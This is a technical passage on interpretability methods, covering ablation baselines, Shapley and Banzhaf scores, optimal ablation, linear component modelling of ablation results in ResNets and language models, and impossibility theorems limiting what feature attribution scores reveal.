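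### The same product with two baselines

The choice of baseline affects additive splits. Suppose the output is y = a·b, where component A supplies a, component B supplies b, and both clean values are 1. Zero ablation gives the baseline (0,0). If a averages 0.5 over the dataset and b averages 0, mean ablation gives the baseline (0.5,0).

| Baseline (a, b) | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A,B) | Interaction | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
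|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the second row, B adds 0.5 when A is at its baseline of a = 0.5 and 1 when A is clean, for an average of 0.75. A adds nothing when b is 0 and 0.5 when b is 1, for an average of 0.25. The two rows have the same network, input, total effect of 1 and rule for dividing it, and differ only in the value that stands for the absence of A.

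For any baseline (p, q), the scores are

score(A) = ½ (1 − p)(1 + q)

score(B) = ½ (1 − q)(1 + p)

and the interaction is (1 − p)(1 − q). The interaction disappears if either component's baseline equals its clean value, since that component then makes no difference.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to settle the choice of replacement by asking how well the model could perform a task if the component carried no information about the input. They measure performance by how far the altered model's predictions diverge from the original model's. The replacement can be any constant or a random value drawn independently of the input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss.

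No such replacement does better, because a random replacement uses different constants on different occasions. Its average loss is an average of the losses for those constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use replacements of this kind, so none can have a lower loss than optimal ablation. The best constant is the mean if everything downstream is linear, the measure is squared error, and the rest of the computation varies independently of the component. Otherwise there is no formula for it, so Li and Janson start at the mean and search by gradient descent.

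One study compared six kinds of ablation of GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers on the name task. One of these, counterfactual mean ablation, uses the average activation over the matched prompts.

| Ablation | Average loss over components | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
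| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since a different constant would have avoided it without revealing anything about the input. Counterfactual and optimal ablation have nearly the same effect for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high for counterfactual ablation, so their effects must differ greatly for some components.

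The choice of ablation method also affects which circuits look good. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections for the name task and ablated everything else. With optimal ablation, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They also tested a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the handmade one. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84–85% less loss than the handmade one. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal ablation as evidence for their method. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the earlier researchers had found the important parts.

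In another experiment, they looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, that recall facts such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. They removed the subject from the prompt, restored some activations and measured how much of the probability of the right answer returned. When they removed the subject by adding noise, no group of five attention layers at the last token recovered more than 20.2%. When they used an optimal constant instead, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average recovery for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Changing how they removed the subject therefore made recall look much more concentrated in a few layers.

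Li and Janson call optimal ablation the unique answer to their question. The lowest loss is unique, although two different constants might achieve it, but it depends on choices already made in the question: the set of prompts, the measure of loss and the decision to look for the best case. If a component writes the same vector on every prompt in the task and the model needs that vector, optimal ablation can keep it and score the component at zero, although deleting the component would ruin the model's performance. Both results are correct, because the component is necessary but carries no information about which prompt the model is processing.

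The best constant may also activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. Li and Janson admit this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since unused duplicate mechanisms would waste capacity. The method does not remove all spoofing either, because no constant is neutral if every possible activation of a component carries a strong signal about the input.

When a researcher ablates several components, the best constant for each also depends on which others she ablates. Optimal ablation gives a value for every set of components, but the baseline varies from set to set. These values can still include interactions, and the method does not specify how to divide those interactions among the components. Li and Janson treat Shapley values as a separate step that researchers could add to any kind of ablation, and concede that there may be no provably correct way to combine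 causal effects into one measure of importance.

### What it means for an input feature to be missing

Methods that score input features face the same choice. A model usually needs a value for every feature, so a researcher who wants to know what it would do without one has to fill the gap. The two most common rules are

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

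where x is the input under study, X is a random input from the data, x_S contains the values of the features in S, and X_rest contains the random values of the others. These are the two value functions that Kumar and colleagues criticised, and only the conditional rule takes the known features into account when filling in the others.

The names for these rules vary. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls the second rule "random" and reserves "interventional" for a third rule, which draws the missing features from the distribution that would result if someone set the known features in the real world. If education affects income, setting education changes the likely values of income under the third rule but not under the second.

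The conditional rule measures how much the expected prediction changes when we learn a feature's value, while the interventional rule measures how much the prediction changes when we alter the feature and leave the others alone. A feature that the model never uses can therefore have a large effect under the conditional rule, but it has none under the interventional rule.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that because of such choices, the uniqueness of the Shapley value cannot justify any particular set of scores. In one of their examples, a model returns y² and ignores x. Almost all the data have x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2 equally often, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. For that case the prediction is 25, about 22.5 above the average. In these data x = 5 implies y = 5, so the conditional rule gives x and y 11.25 each, while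 the interventional rule gives x nothing and y the full 22.5.

They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional rule also gave scores to the other seven. The rule is also very sensitive to sparse data. If a patient shares no exact value with any other patient, each feature alone identifies that patient, and all the features get equal scores. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating similar values as equal, which helped, but they found no clear way to decide how similar the values should be.

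Their claim that conditional scores also violate additivity is weaker. They give y a score of 22.5 for the function y² and 0 for the function x, but 13.25 for the sum of the two functions. The scores don't add up because the list of features changes, with one feature for each separate function and two for the sum. If both features are listed throughout, y scores 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25.

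Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare each input with one explicit baseline, a method they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that, for a given baseline, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the rule for unused features and two further conditions. First, changing units does not change the scores. Second, if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score.

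If a condition about proportional scores replaces the last one, the only method becomes integrated gradients, the slope-averaging method. The two methods can differ even with the same baseline. Take the smaller of two inputs, with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the second input, and Baseline Shapley gives each input 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley, which does not follow from their definition.)

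Someone still has to choose the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that setting every feature to zero can produce odd scores, because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. For example, a temperature of zero is much colder in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit the reader. For an applicant refused a loan, the baseline could be someone of the same age with more education. Age then scores zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. If no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over many baselines.

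### Is a relative answer an arbitrary one?

Because every score depends on a baseline that the researcher chooses, she may seem free to make any component as important as she likes. For the product a·b, if b's baseline is 0, the total effect is 1 whatever the baseline p for a, and A's score is ½(1 − p). That score is 0 when p is 1, ½ when p is 0, and 1 when p is −1. By choosing p, the researcher can split the whole total between A and B in any way.

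An answer can be relative and still be definite. A car's speed relative to the road differs from its speed relative to another car, and a person can be wrong about either. Northcott makes the same case with a field in which each strain and each fertiliser covers a third of the plants. If the farmer can either sow the strain Expensive on two thirds of the field or use the fertiliser SuperGro on half of it, the strain would raise the average height by 2.5 cm and the fertiliser by 7.5 cm, so she should spend her money on fertiliser. If she can instead sow Expensive everywhere or use SuperGro on only 40% of the field, the gains are 5 cm and 3 cm, so she should buy the strain. The ranking reverses because her options have changed, and she can test either answer by planting.

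This reply shows that a stated comparison has a correct answer, but not that the comparison is worth making. The farmer's alternatives come from what she can buy, and the engineer's from what will remain after she deletes a component. A researcher who only wants to know how a network works has no such outside guide. She can guard against picking a convenient baseline by choosing it before she sees the scores and by repeating the experiment with others. In Li and Janson's comparison, mean, resample and optimal ablation all ranked components much as counterfactual ablation did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, though the effect sizes differed severalfold. Zero ablation was the exception, with a correlation of 0.59.

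The reply also works better for differences than for shares. Once the researcher has stated the baseline, the task and the treatment of the other components, the effect of ablating A is a single measurable number, which she can report without dividing anything. But such differences are not parts of a total. In the product with a baseline of (0,0), which is an AND gate, each difference equals the whole joint effect. To know the effect of ablating both components, she has to measure it or estimate it from the cases she has measured.

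## Additive scores as predictions of ablation results

A researcher can use additive scores to predict the results of ablations she has not run. Each score is a component's slope in a linear model of the output, and she judges the scores by how closely the linear model's predictions match measured outputs. She does not have to justify assigning a component a particular share of a joint effect. She can treat the difference between predicted and measured outputs as error and report its size alongside the scores.

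### A linear fit to four measurements

For the two-component example, with bits x_A and x_B that are 1 for clean and 0 for baseline, the model is

prediction = c + score(A) · x_A + score(B) · x_B

where c is a constant. Least squares finds the constant and the scores that give the lowest average squared error. If all four on/off states count equally, c is −0.75, A's score is 3.5 and B's is 2.5.

| Clean components | Measured output | Predicted output | Measured minus predicted |
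|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| A | 2 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| A, B | 6 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

The measured outputs have a variance of 5.19 and the squared errors average 0.56, so the model explains 89% of the variance (R² = 0.89).

A's score is 3.5 because A adds 2 when B is off and 5 when B is on, and both cases have equal weight. This is also A's Shapley value, but here it comes from minimising error rather than from the axioms. The error at every point is 0.75, a quarter of the interaction of 3, so the fit would be exact if there were no interaction.

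### How the ablation rate changes the scores

With three or more components, equal weighting can give different scores from the Shapley value. In a three-way AND gate, each component affects the output in only one of the four states of the other two, so its slope is 1/4, while its Shapley value is 1/3.

The slopes under equal weighting are called Banzhaf values, after John Banzhaf, who wrote about weighted voting in 1965. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) credit Hammer and Holzman with showing that these values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation.

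Equal weighting means that about half the components are off in a typical run, which would ruin the performance of many networks. Researchers therefore often ablate fewer. Suppose that in each run a researcher keeps every component clean with probability p, independently of the others. We can write the output as

v = v₀ + x_A · m

where v₀ is the output with A at baseline and m is A's marginal contribution. Both depend only on the other components, so they are independent of x_A. Since all the on/off bits are independent, A's least-squares slope is the covariance of x_A and v divided by the variance of x_A:

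score(A) = Cov(x_A, v) / Var(x_A) = Var(x_A) · E[m] / Var(x_A) = E[m].

The slope is therefore A's average marginal contribution over the sets that the experiment produces. In the three-way AND gate, m is 1 if both other components are clean and 0 otherwise. Both are clean with probability p², so the slope is p².

| Probability of keeping each component | Score of each component | Sum of the three scores | Variance explained |
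|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.43 | 90% |

The gate is the same in every row, with a total effect of 1. If the researcher rarely ablates anything, the gate looks almost additive, because removing any one component eliminates the output and she seldom removes two at once.

For any value function, Marichal and Mathonet's formula for the slopes becomes

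score(i) = Σ p^(|T| − 1) d(T), summed over all sets T that contain i,

because component i completes the set T only if the other |T| − 1 members are clean. As p approaches 0, only the component's own dividend remains, which is its first-in effect. As p approaches 1, every dividend counts in full and the slope approaches the last-in effect. In the two-component example, A's score is 2 + 3p, which rises from 2 to 5.

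The choice of p depends on which ablations the researcher wants to predict. If she plans to remove a few components from a working model, she should fit the scores to runs in which most components are clean. Those scores may be inaccurate if she wants to predict how a small circuit performs with the rest of the network off.

### The Shapley value as a weighted fit

Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley value is the average of these slopes over all p from 0 to 1, weighted equally. For the three-way AND gate, the average of p² is 1/3. More generally, the average of p^(|T| − 1) is 1/|T|, so each dividend is divided equally among the members of T. The Shapley value therefore suits someone who has no idea what proportion of the components will be off.

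It is also the solution to a single least-squares problem. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, trace this result to work by Charnes and others in 1988. With v(none) set to 0, the Shapley values are the scores that minimise

Σ weight(S) · [v(S) − the sum of the scores of the components in S]²

over all sets except the empty set and the full set, provided that the scores sum to v(all). The weights are

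weight(S) = 1 / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets count most. With 144 heads, all the sets of one head together have about 36 times the weight of all the sets of 72 heads. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, uses this form.

Requiring the scores to sum to the total can make the other predictions worse. For the three-way AND gate, the Shapley values predict outputs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as the number of clean components rises from none to three. The first and last are exact, but the average squared error over all eight sets is 0.21, almost twice the variance of the output. R² is therefore −0.9, which means predicting the average output every time would be more accurate. The unconstrained fit has an error of 0.06, but it predicts 0.5 for the clean run, where the output is 1.

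This problem also occurs in practice. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which SHAP scores for input features had a negative R² and a fitted linear model did much better. Such results make Shapley values a poor choice for predicting what happens when many inputs are missing, though not wrong as a way to divide the total.

### Component modelling on real networks

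Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran the main test of additive scores as predictions in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They use "component modelling" to mean predicting how ablations change a model's output, and "component attribution" to mean doing so with a linear model. They concede that a linear model is plainly the wrong form for a network with nonlinear interactions, and ask whether it predicts well anyway.

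One of their networks was ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Its components were 22,720 convolution filters, which respond to patterns in small patches of an image. In each of 100,000 ablations, they set the weights of a random 5% of the filters to zero. For each test image, they recorded the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. They fitted a separate linear model for each image and used it to predict the results of new random ablations.

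The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, while adding up single-ablation effects gave a correlation of only 0.34. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, which is roughly 42% for the fitted scores and 12% for the single-ablation effects. The slopes approach the single-ablation effects as the ablation rate falls to zero. But even a rate of 5% switches off 1,136 filters at once, and a filter's effect in that state can be very different from its effect in the intact network.

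For ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, the correlation was 0.74 when the test ablations removed 10% of the filters, as in the fitting runs, and 0.68 when they removed 15%. For ResNet-50, scores fitted at an ablation rate of 5% predicted small ablations better than scores fitted at 10%, but predicted large ones less well. When Shah and colleagues halved activations in ResNet-18 instead of setting them to zero, the average correlation stayed above 0.75 for most rates between 1% and 40%, which suggests that the effects of milder changes are closer to additive.

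Some of the remaining error could come from estimating thousands of slopes from a limited number of runs. But for ResNet-18, interactions probably explain most of the error, because using a fifth of the runs lowered the correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65. Correlation also doesn't detect errors of scale, so it would still be perfect if every predicted change were half its true size.

### From predictions to edits

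Shah and colleagues next used the scores to choose which components to ablate. They compared each component's average score on a few target images with its average on reference images, then ablated those with the largest differences in the desired direction.

| Aim | Components ablated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one misclassified photograph | 3 | The label changed from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen" |
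| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | Accuracy on the class fell from 66% to 20% |
| Recognise waterbirds photographed on land | 210 | Accuracy on the worst group rose from 64% to 83% |
| Recognise blond hair on men | 26 | Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47% to 85% |
| Ignore a blue square planted in the training data | 25 | Accuracy on images with the square rose from 37% to 84% |
| Ignore misleading text added to images | 300 | Accuracy on these images rose from 51% to 89% |

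Most of the edits had little effect on other images, although the edit for blond hair reduced overall test accuracy by 5%. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations in that the researchers selected the ablated sets rather than drawing them at random, but weaker in that an edit can succeed even if the scores only rank the components well. The researchers also tuned the number of components to ablate.

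Shah and colleagues don't claim that ablation is the best way to edit a model. They acknowledge a dispute over whether locating a behaviour helps with editing, and cite Hase and others, who found that locating facts in language models did not necessarily help researchers change them.

### Language models

The same method worked on two language models. Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors and measured how well the model predicted the next token in short stories. With scores fitted at an ablation rate of 2.5%, the average correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.89 for test ablations of 1%, 0.85 for 2.5% and 0.83 for 5%. For Phi-2, a larger model that answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58.

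These scores are specific to each example, so a new prompt needs new ablations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes learning a function that scores the sources in a prompt from the model's attention weights. The function is trained to predict ablation results, and can then score new prompts without further ablations.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) score attention heads for a whole task. They ablate random sets of heads, measure accuracy and fit a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many small slopes to exactly zero. If only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add, this can identify them with far fewer runs than heads. They explicitly assume additivity and treat interactions as noise.

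Bair and colleagues used 100 runs to identify five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Removing these five lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 41 percentage points on average, but accuracy on general tests by only 1 point. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the drop in mathematics was 60 points. They take such results as support for the linear approximation, but finding a few important heads is an easier test than predicting the results of new ablations. With 100 runs, the fitted scores also recovered on average only a third of the top five heads identified by single ablations, partly because two heads accounted for most of the effect.

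A comparison of the linear fit with two slower searches gives some evidence of interactions. The first search ablates every head separately and removes the five with the largest effects. The second retests the remaining heads after each choice. On a test of whether the model would swear, the first search lowered performance by 60 points and the second by 88. The second search was also better on the other three tasks. If the effects were additive, retesting would have made no difference. The linear fit lowered performance on the swearing task by 85 points, perhaps because its random ablations also tested heads while others were off.

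Butler and colleagues model interactions directly with ProxySPEX. They ablated heads in groups of three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and fitted both a Lasso and a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions. They then used each model to choose which heads to keep for answering history questions. The heads chosen with the trees consistently gave higher accuracy. But Bair and colleagues found that their linear method was about as good as ProxySPEX at finding five mathematics heads, though they gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of its original number of runs and restricted it to three layers. Interactions also have more chance to matter in the history task, because pruning a large share of a layer takes the model further from its intact state than removing five heads does.

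### What a good average fit can miss

Enouen and Liu suggest trusting Shapley scores for input features if an additive model can match the full model's accuracy, and being wary of them if it cannot. The equivalent check for components is whether a linear model explains most of the variance in ablation results. But the variance explained is an average over the sets of components in the experiment, and a backup component may matter only in sets that rarely occur.

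In the backup case, A and C supply the same signal, and removing both reduces the output from 5 to 0. The table shows the predictions of linear models fitted at different ablation rates.

| Probability of keeping each component | Score of A, and of C | Score of B | Variance explained | Predicted loss from removing A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.97 | 82% | 0.94 |
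| 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 97% | 0.10 |

As ablations become rarer, the average fit improves while the prediction for this pair gets worse. In the bottom row, A and C are both off in one run in 10,000, so an error of almost 5 barely affects the average.

Testing on new ablations doesn't solve this if the researcher draws them in the same way. At the 5% rate used for ResNet-50, any particular pair of filters is off together in only about one run in 400. The danger comes from using the scores to choose which components to remove. An engineer who prunes the lowest-scoring components would remove A and C together and lose the whole output. Dixit and colleagues saw a milder case in Mixtral, where removing the lowest-scoring expert did no harm but removing the lowest five did.

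Adding a term for each pair of components improves the additive model. In the backup case with p = 0.9, the model then explains 99% of the variance and predicts a loss of 4.76 from removing A and C. But a large network has far more pairs than components, and both components in a given pair are off together in only a few runs.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a more targeted search. The researcher first removes the components that seem to perform the task, then ranks the rest by how much their ablation effects have grown. In our example, removing A raises the effect of ablating C from 0 to 5, while the effect of ablating an irrelevant component stays at zero. The paper shows that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup like C from an irrelevant component, and that the growth is a sum of interactions with the removed components. On the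 task of completing a sentence with the right name, the method recovered backup heads that earlier researchers had documented. The method depends on which components are removed first, because a backup for some other component may show no growth.

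## What additive scores can reveal about a model's behaviour

People often use additive scores to answer a simple question about one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's result, or whether the output responds at all to the hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from a large family of methods can be no better than random guessing for such questions. This limit is separate from the lack of a unique split, because it holds even for models without interactions. The theorem concerns input features, so it applies only partly to network components.

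### The theorem

The family consists of all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For a model f and an input x, complete scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline distribution.

Suppose a user wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model:

- H₀: a small increase in income raises the output for this applicant.
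- H₁: a small increase in income lowers it.

She computes the scores and applies some rule that turns them into a probability of choosing H₁. The rule can be as simple as checking the sign of income's score, or as complicated as a second neural network that takes all the scores. Two numbers describe its quality:

specificity = the lowest probability of choosing H₀, over all models for which H₀ is true

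sensitivity = the lowest probability of choosing H₁, over all models for which H₁ is true

A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1, which sum to 2. Someone who ignores the scores and picks H₁ at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any other rate of guessing also gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better:

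specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

If a rule is right at least 95% of the time whenever H₀ is true, then it is right at most 5% of the time for some models where H₁ is true.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the hypotheses concern only the model's behaviour near x, while the baseline distribution gives some weight to inputs further away. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave the same near x but differ elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes moderately rich and note that neural networks easily qualify.

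The theorem limits what anyone can infer from scores that are complete and linear. The two properties can coexist, since the Shapley value has both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) therefore misdescribes the theorem as showing that they cannot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also misdescribes it, as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

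### The argument with one feature

With a single feature, completeness leaves no choice about the score:

score = f(x) − E[f(X)].

All complete methods therefore give the same score, and there is no joint effect to divide. The score depends on the output at x and on an average over the whole baseline distribution, but we want to know the slope at x. Changing the function far from x changes the average, and therefore the score, without changing that slope.

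For example, let the feature range from 0 to 10 with all baseline values equally likely, and let x be 5. We care about the model's behaviour between 4.5 and 5.5, which has 10% of the baseline weight. The table shows six functions that equal 0 at x = 5, average 0 between 4.5 and 5.5, and are constant outside that range.

| Behaviour between 4.5 and 5.5 | Output elsewhere | Average output | Score |
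|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 | −2 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rises by 1 | 2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Falls by 1 | −2 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Falls by 1 | 2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Stays at 0 | −2 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Stays at 0 | 2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |

A user who sees a score of 1.8 cannot tell whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near x, even if she also knows the prediction. Different constants would produce any other score. (A neural network computes a continuous function, so it would need steep ramps where these functions jump. The ramps alter the average slightly, and a small change to the constants makes up for it.)

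To see why the bound holds, suppose two models both have a score of 1.8, but the first rises near x and the second falls. A rule based only on the score must choose H₁ with the same probability q for both. It is right about the first model with probability 1 − q and about the second with probability q. The specificity is therefore at most 1 − q and the sensitivity at most q.

For several features, the construction uses models that add up one term per feature:

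f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Linearity lets us score these terms one at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients give zero to any feature that a term ignores, so each feature's score comes only from its own term:

score(i) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)].

Changing each term far from xᵢ can then produce any list of scores without affecting the model near x.

Every interaction in these models is zero, so sharing dividends by any weights, or adding the features in any order, gives the same scores, and the problem remains. Reporting interactions undivided does not help either, because the main effect of feature i at xᵢ is the same number as its score. It does help to report the main effect as a curve over all values of the feature, as Lengerich and colleagues do for their medical and housing models. In an additive model, the slope of this curve at xᵢ answers the question exactly, but a method that reports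 only one point of the curve loses this information.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of a positive score at a model's maximum, which is evidence only against interpreting a score by its sign. Bilodeau and colleagues rule out every way of interpreting a score, unless the user knows more about the model.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. The first is recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a better decision. As in the income example, one hypothesis is that a small increase in a feature helps, and the other is that it hurts.

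The second task is to find spurious features, which a model should not respond to, such as the hospital's stamp on an X-ray. H₀ is that the output stays the same when the feature changes a little, and H₁ is that it does not. The flat functions in the table have the same scores as the sloping ones, so the bound of 1 applies again.

Scores can be more useful for determining whether a model uses a feature anywhere. If it doesn't, the feature's SHAP score is zero under the interventional rule, so a nonzero score proves that it does. Yet a rule that chooses "used" whenever the score is nonzero has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, which still sum to only 1. The sensitivity is 0 because some models use the feature heavily but happen to give an output at x that equals their average.

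Someone who always answered "not used" would have the same specificity and sensitivity, but would never detect a spurious feature. The bound describes the worst models on each side, so a rule can meet it and still be useful for many other models. Whether this also applies to local questions depends on which models people use.

### Smooth functions and trained networks

The functions in the table are artificial, with a narrow region of interest and a sudden change on either side, but smooth functions can also be misleading.

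A quadratic is one example, and it also shows how much the baseline matters. Let f(t) = at + bt², where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let x = 1. If the baseline has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average output is b. Then

score = (a + b) − b = a

slope at x = a + 2b.

The two have opposite signs with probability arctan(2)/π, or about 35%. If the baseline is the single value 0.5 instead, the score is 0.5a + 0.75b, and the signs differ only about 4% of the time. A baseline close to x makes the score a better guide to behaviour near x, because the score then compares x with a nearby point. This is a reason to choose a near baseline for recourse, although the score is then less useful for explaining how x differs from a typical input.

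Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, comparing the behaviour they inferred from attribution scores with the networks' actual behaviour. On image data, all the methods they tested performed close to chance.

These experiments matter mainly because nobody had designed the networks to be misleading. The theorem alone would still allow additive scores to work very well on every network that anyone trains.

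### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. They report that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the one-feature example, a user who wants to know the effect of raising the feature from 5 to 5.1 can run the model at both values and see whether the output rises by 0.1, falls by 0.1 or stays the same.

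A question about a whole neighbourhood takes more. Suppose the output responds to a feature at only a fraction q of the inputs near x. The chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model responds to a feature on 5% of inputs, 59 independent random tests reduce the chance of missing every response to below 5%. If it responds on only 0.1% of inputs, the user needs about 3,000 tests. Repeated tests can't prove that a model never responds to a feature, but unlike additive scores, they let the user calculate the chance of having missed responses that occur on a given share of inputs.

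Additive scores don't necessarily save computation. Exact Shapley values for 20 features require the model's output for about a million sets of features, each averaged over many baseline inputs, and sampling methods still use many evaluations.

Querying a model directly requires a particular question. A user without one might prefer the general summary that attribution methods provide, but she would have to treat the scores as a source of ideas and test any idea before acting on it. Querying also requires access to the model, which an applicant who receives a list of scores from a bank usually lacks.

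### How far the worst case reaches

One objection to the theorem is that it allows too many models. A user often knows that a model belongs to a narrower class, which can make the scores useful. If the model is linear and x lies above the baseline average, a positive score means that raising the feature raises the output. If the output only ever rises or only ever falls as the feature increases, comparing x with a single lower baseline value also shows the direction.

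Even when a model is known to only rise or only fall with a feature, the sign of a score averaged over many baselines may not show which. Let the feature again range uniformly from 0 to 10, and let x be 6. Suppose one model returns the feature's value but adds 100 above 9. It rises everywhere, and its average is 15, so the score is 6 − 15 = −9. A second model returns the negative of the feature's value. It falls everywhere, and its score is −6 + 5 = −1. Both scores are negative, even though x is above the average baseline value of 5.

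A second objection is that a researcher has one trained network, not a whole class of them. She can compare the scores with the results of direct queries on a sample of inputs to find out whether the scores are reliable for this network. The theorem allows this because the queries supply information that the scores lack. If the two agree well, she can use the scores for further inputs of the same kind. The image experiments suggest that the scores will sometimes fail this check, so a researcher who skips it has no grounds for assuming they are reliable.

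The theorem also concerns the scores for one input. With a single feature, the difference between the scores at two inputs equals the difference in output, because the average cancels. A user who has the scores at 5 and at 5.1 knows how the output changes between them. But she could learn this by just running the model at both inputs.

The remaining objection is that the construction needs inputs with a range of values, such as incomes or pixel values, so that the function can be changed between and beyond the points that matter. A component that a researcher switches on or off has only two values, so it leaves no room for such changes.

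### When scores rule something out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) replace particular questions, such as recourse, with the general question of whether the explanation adds anything to what the user already knows. They begin with a class of functions the user considers possible. After seeing the prediction at x, she can discard every function that gives a different prediction there. The explanation then lets her discard every function that would have had a different explanation.

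An explanation may rule out a few functions but leave the remaining class just as varied as before. Günther and colleagues therefore measure the class's Rademacher complexity. To compute it, we draw n random inputs, label each +1 or −1 at random, and find the function in the class that best matches the labels. The complexity is the average quality of this match. They call an explanation informative if it lowers this complexity.

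The slope of a linear function is highly informative in this sense, because the slope and one prediction determine the whole function. The slope of a decision tree gives the user little information, because the tree's output is piecewise constant. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the user can discard only trees that have a step exactly at x. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is also uninformative, although it describes the model faithfully.

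For SHAP scores, the answer depends on the class:

| Functions the user considers possible | SHAP scores |
|---|---|
| Decision trees of any depth | Uninformative |
| Sums of one tree of any depth per feature | Uninformative |
| Decision trees up to a fixed depth | Informative with enough random inputs |
| Functions that are constant within each cell of a known grid | Informative with enough random inputs |

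The proof for deep trees resembles the argument of Bilodeau and colleagues. With two features, the SHAP scores at x depend on the model's overall average output and its outputs along two lines, one where the first feature equals x₁ and one where the second equals x₂. A random input almost never lies on either line, so a tree with enough tiny leaves can match any labels at the random inputs without changing the average or the outputs on these lines. The scores therefore don't constrain the model's outputs at the random inputs.

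The second row also has no interactions. As Bordt and von Luxburg showed, SHAP correctly gives the value of each feature's term relative to its average. The scores are still uninformative, because a deep tree can give any output at other values of the feature. A tree of fixed depth has a limited number of leaves. If matching the labels takes all of them, there is little room left to adjust the tree's outputs to get the average that would produce those scores.

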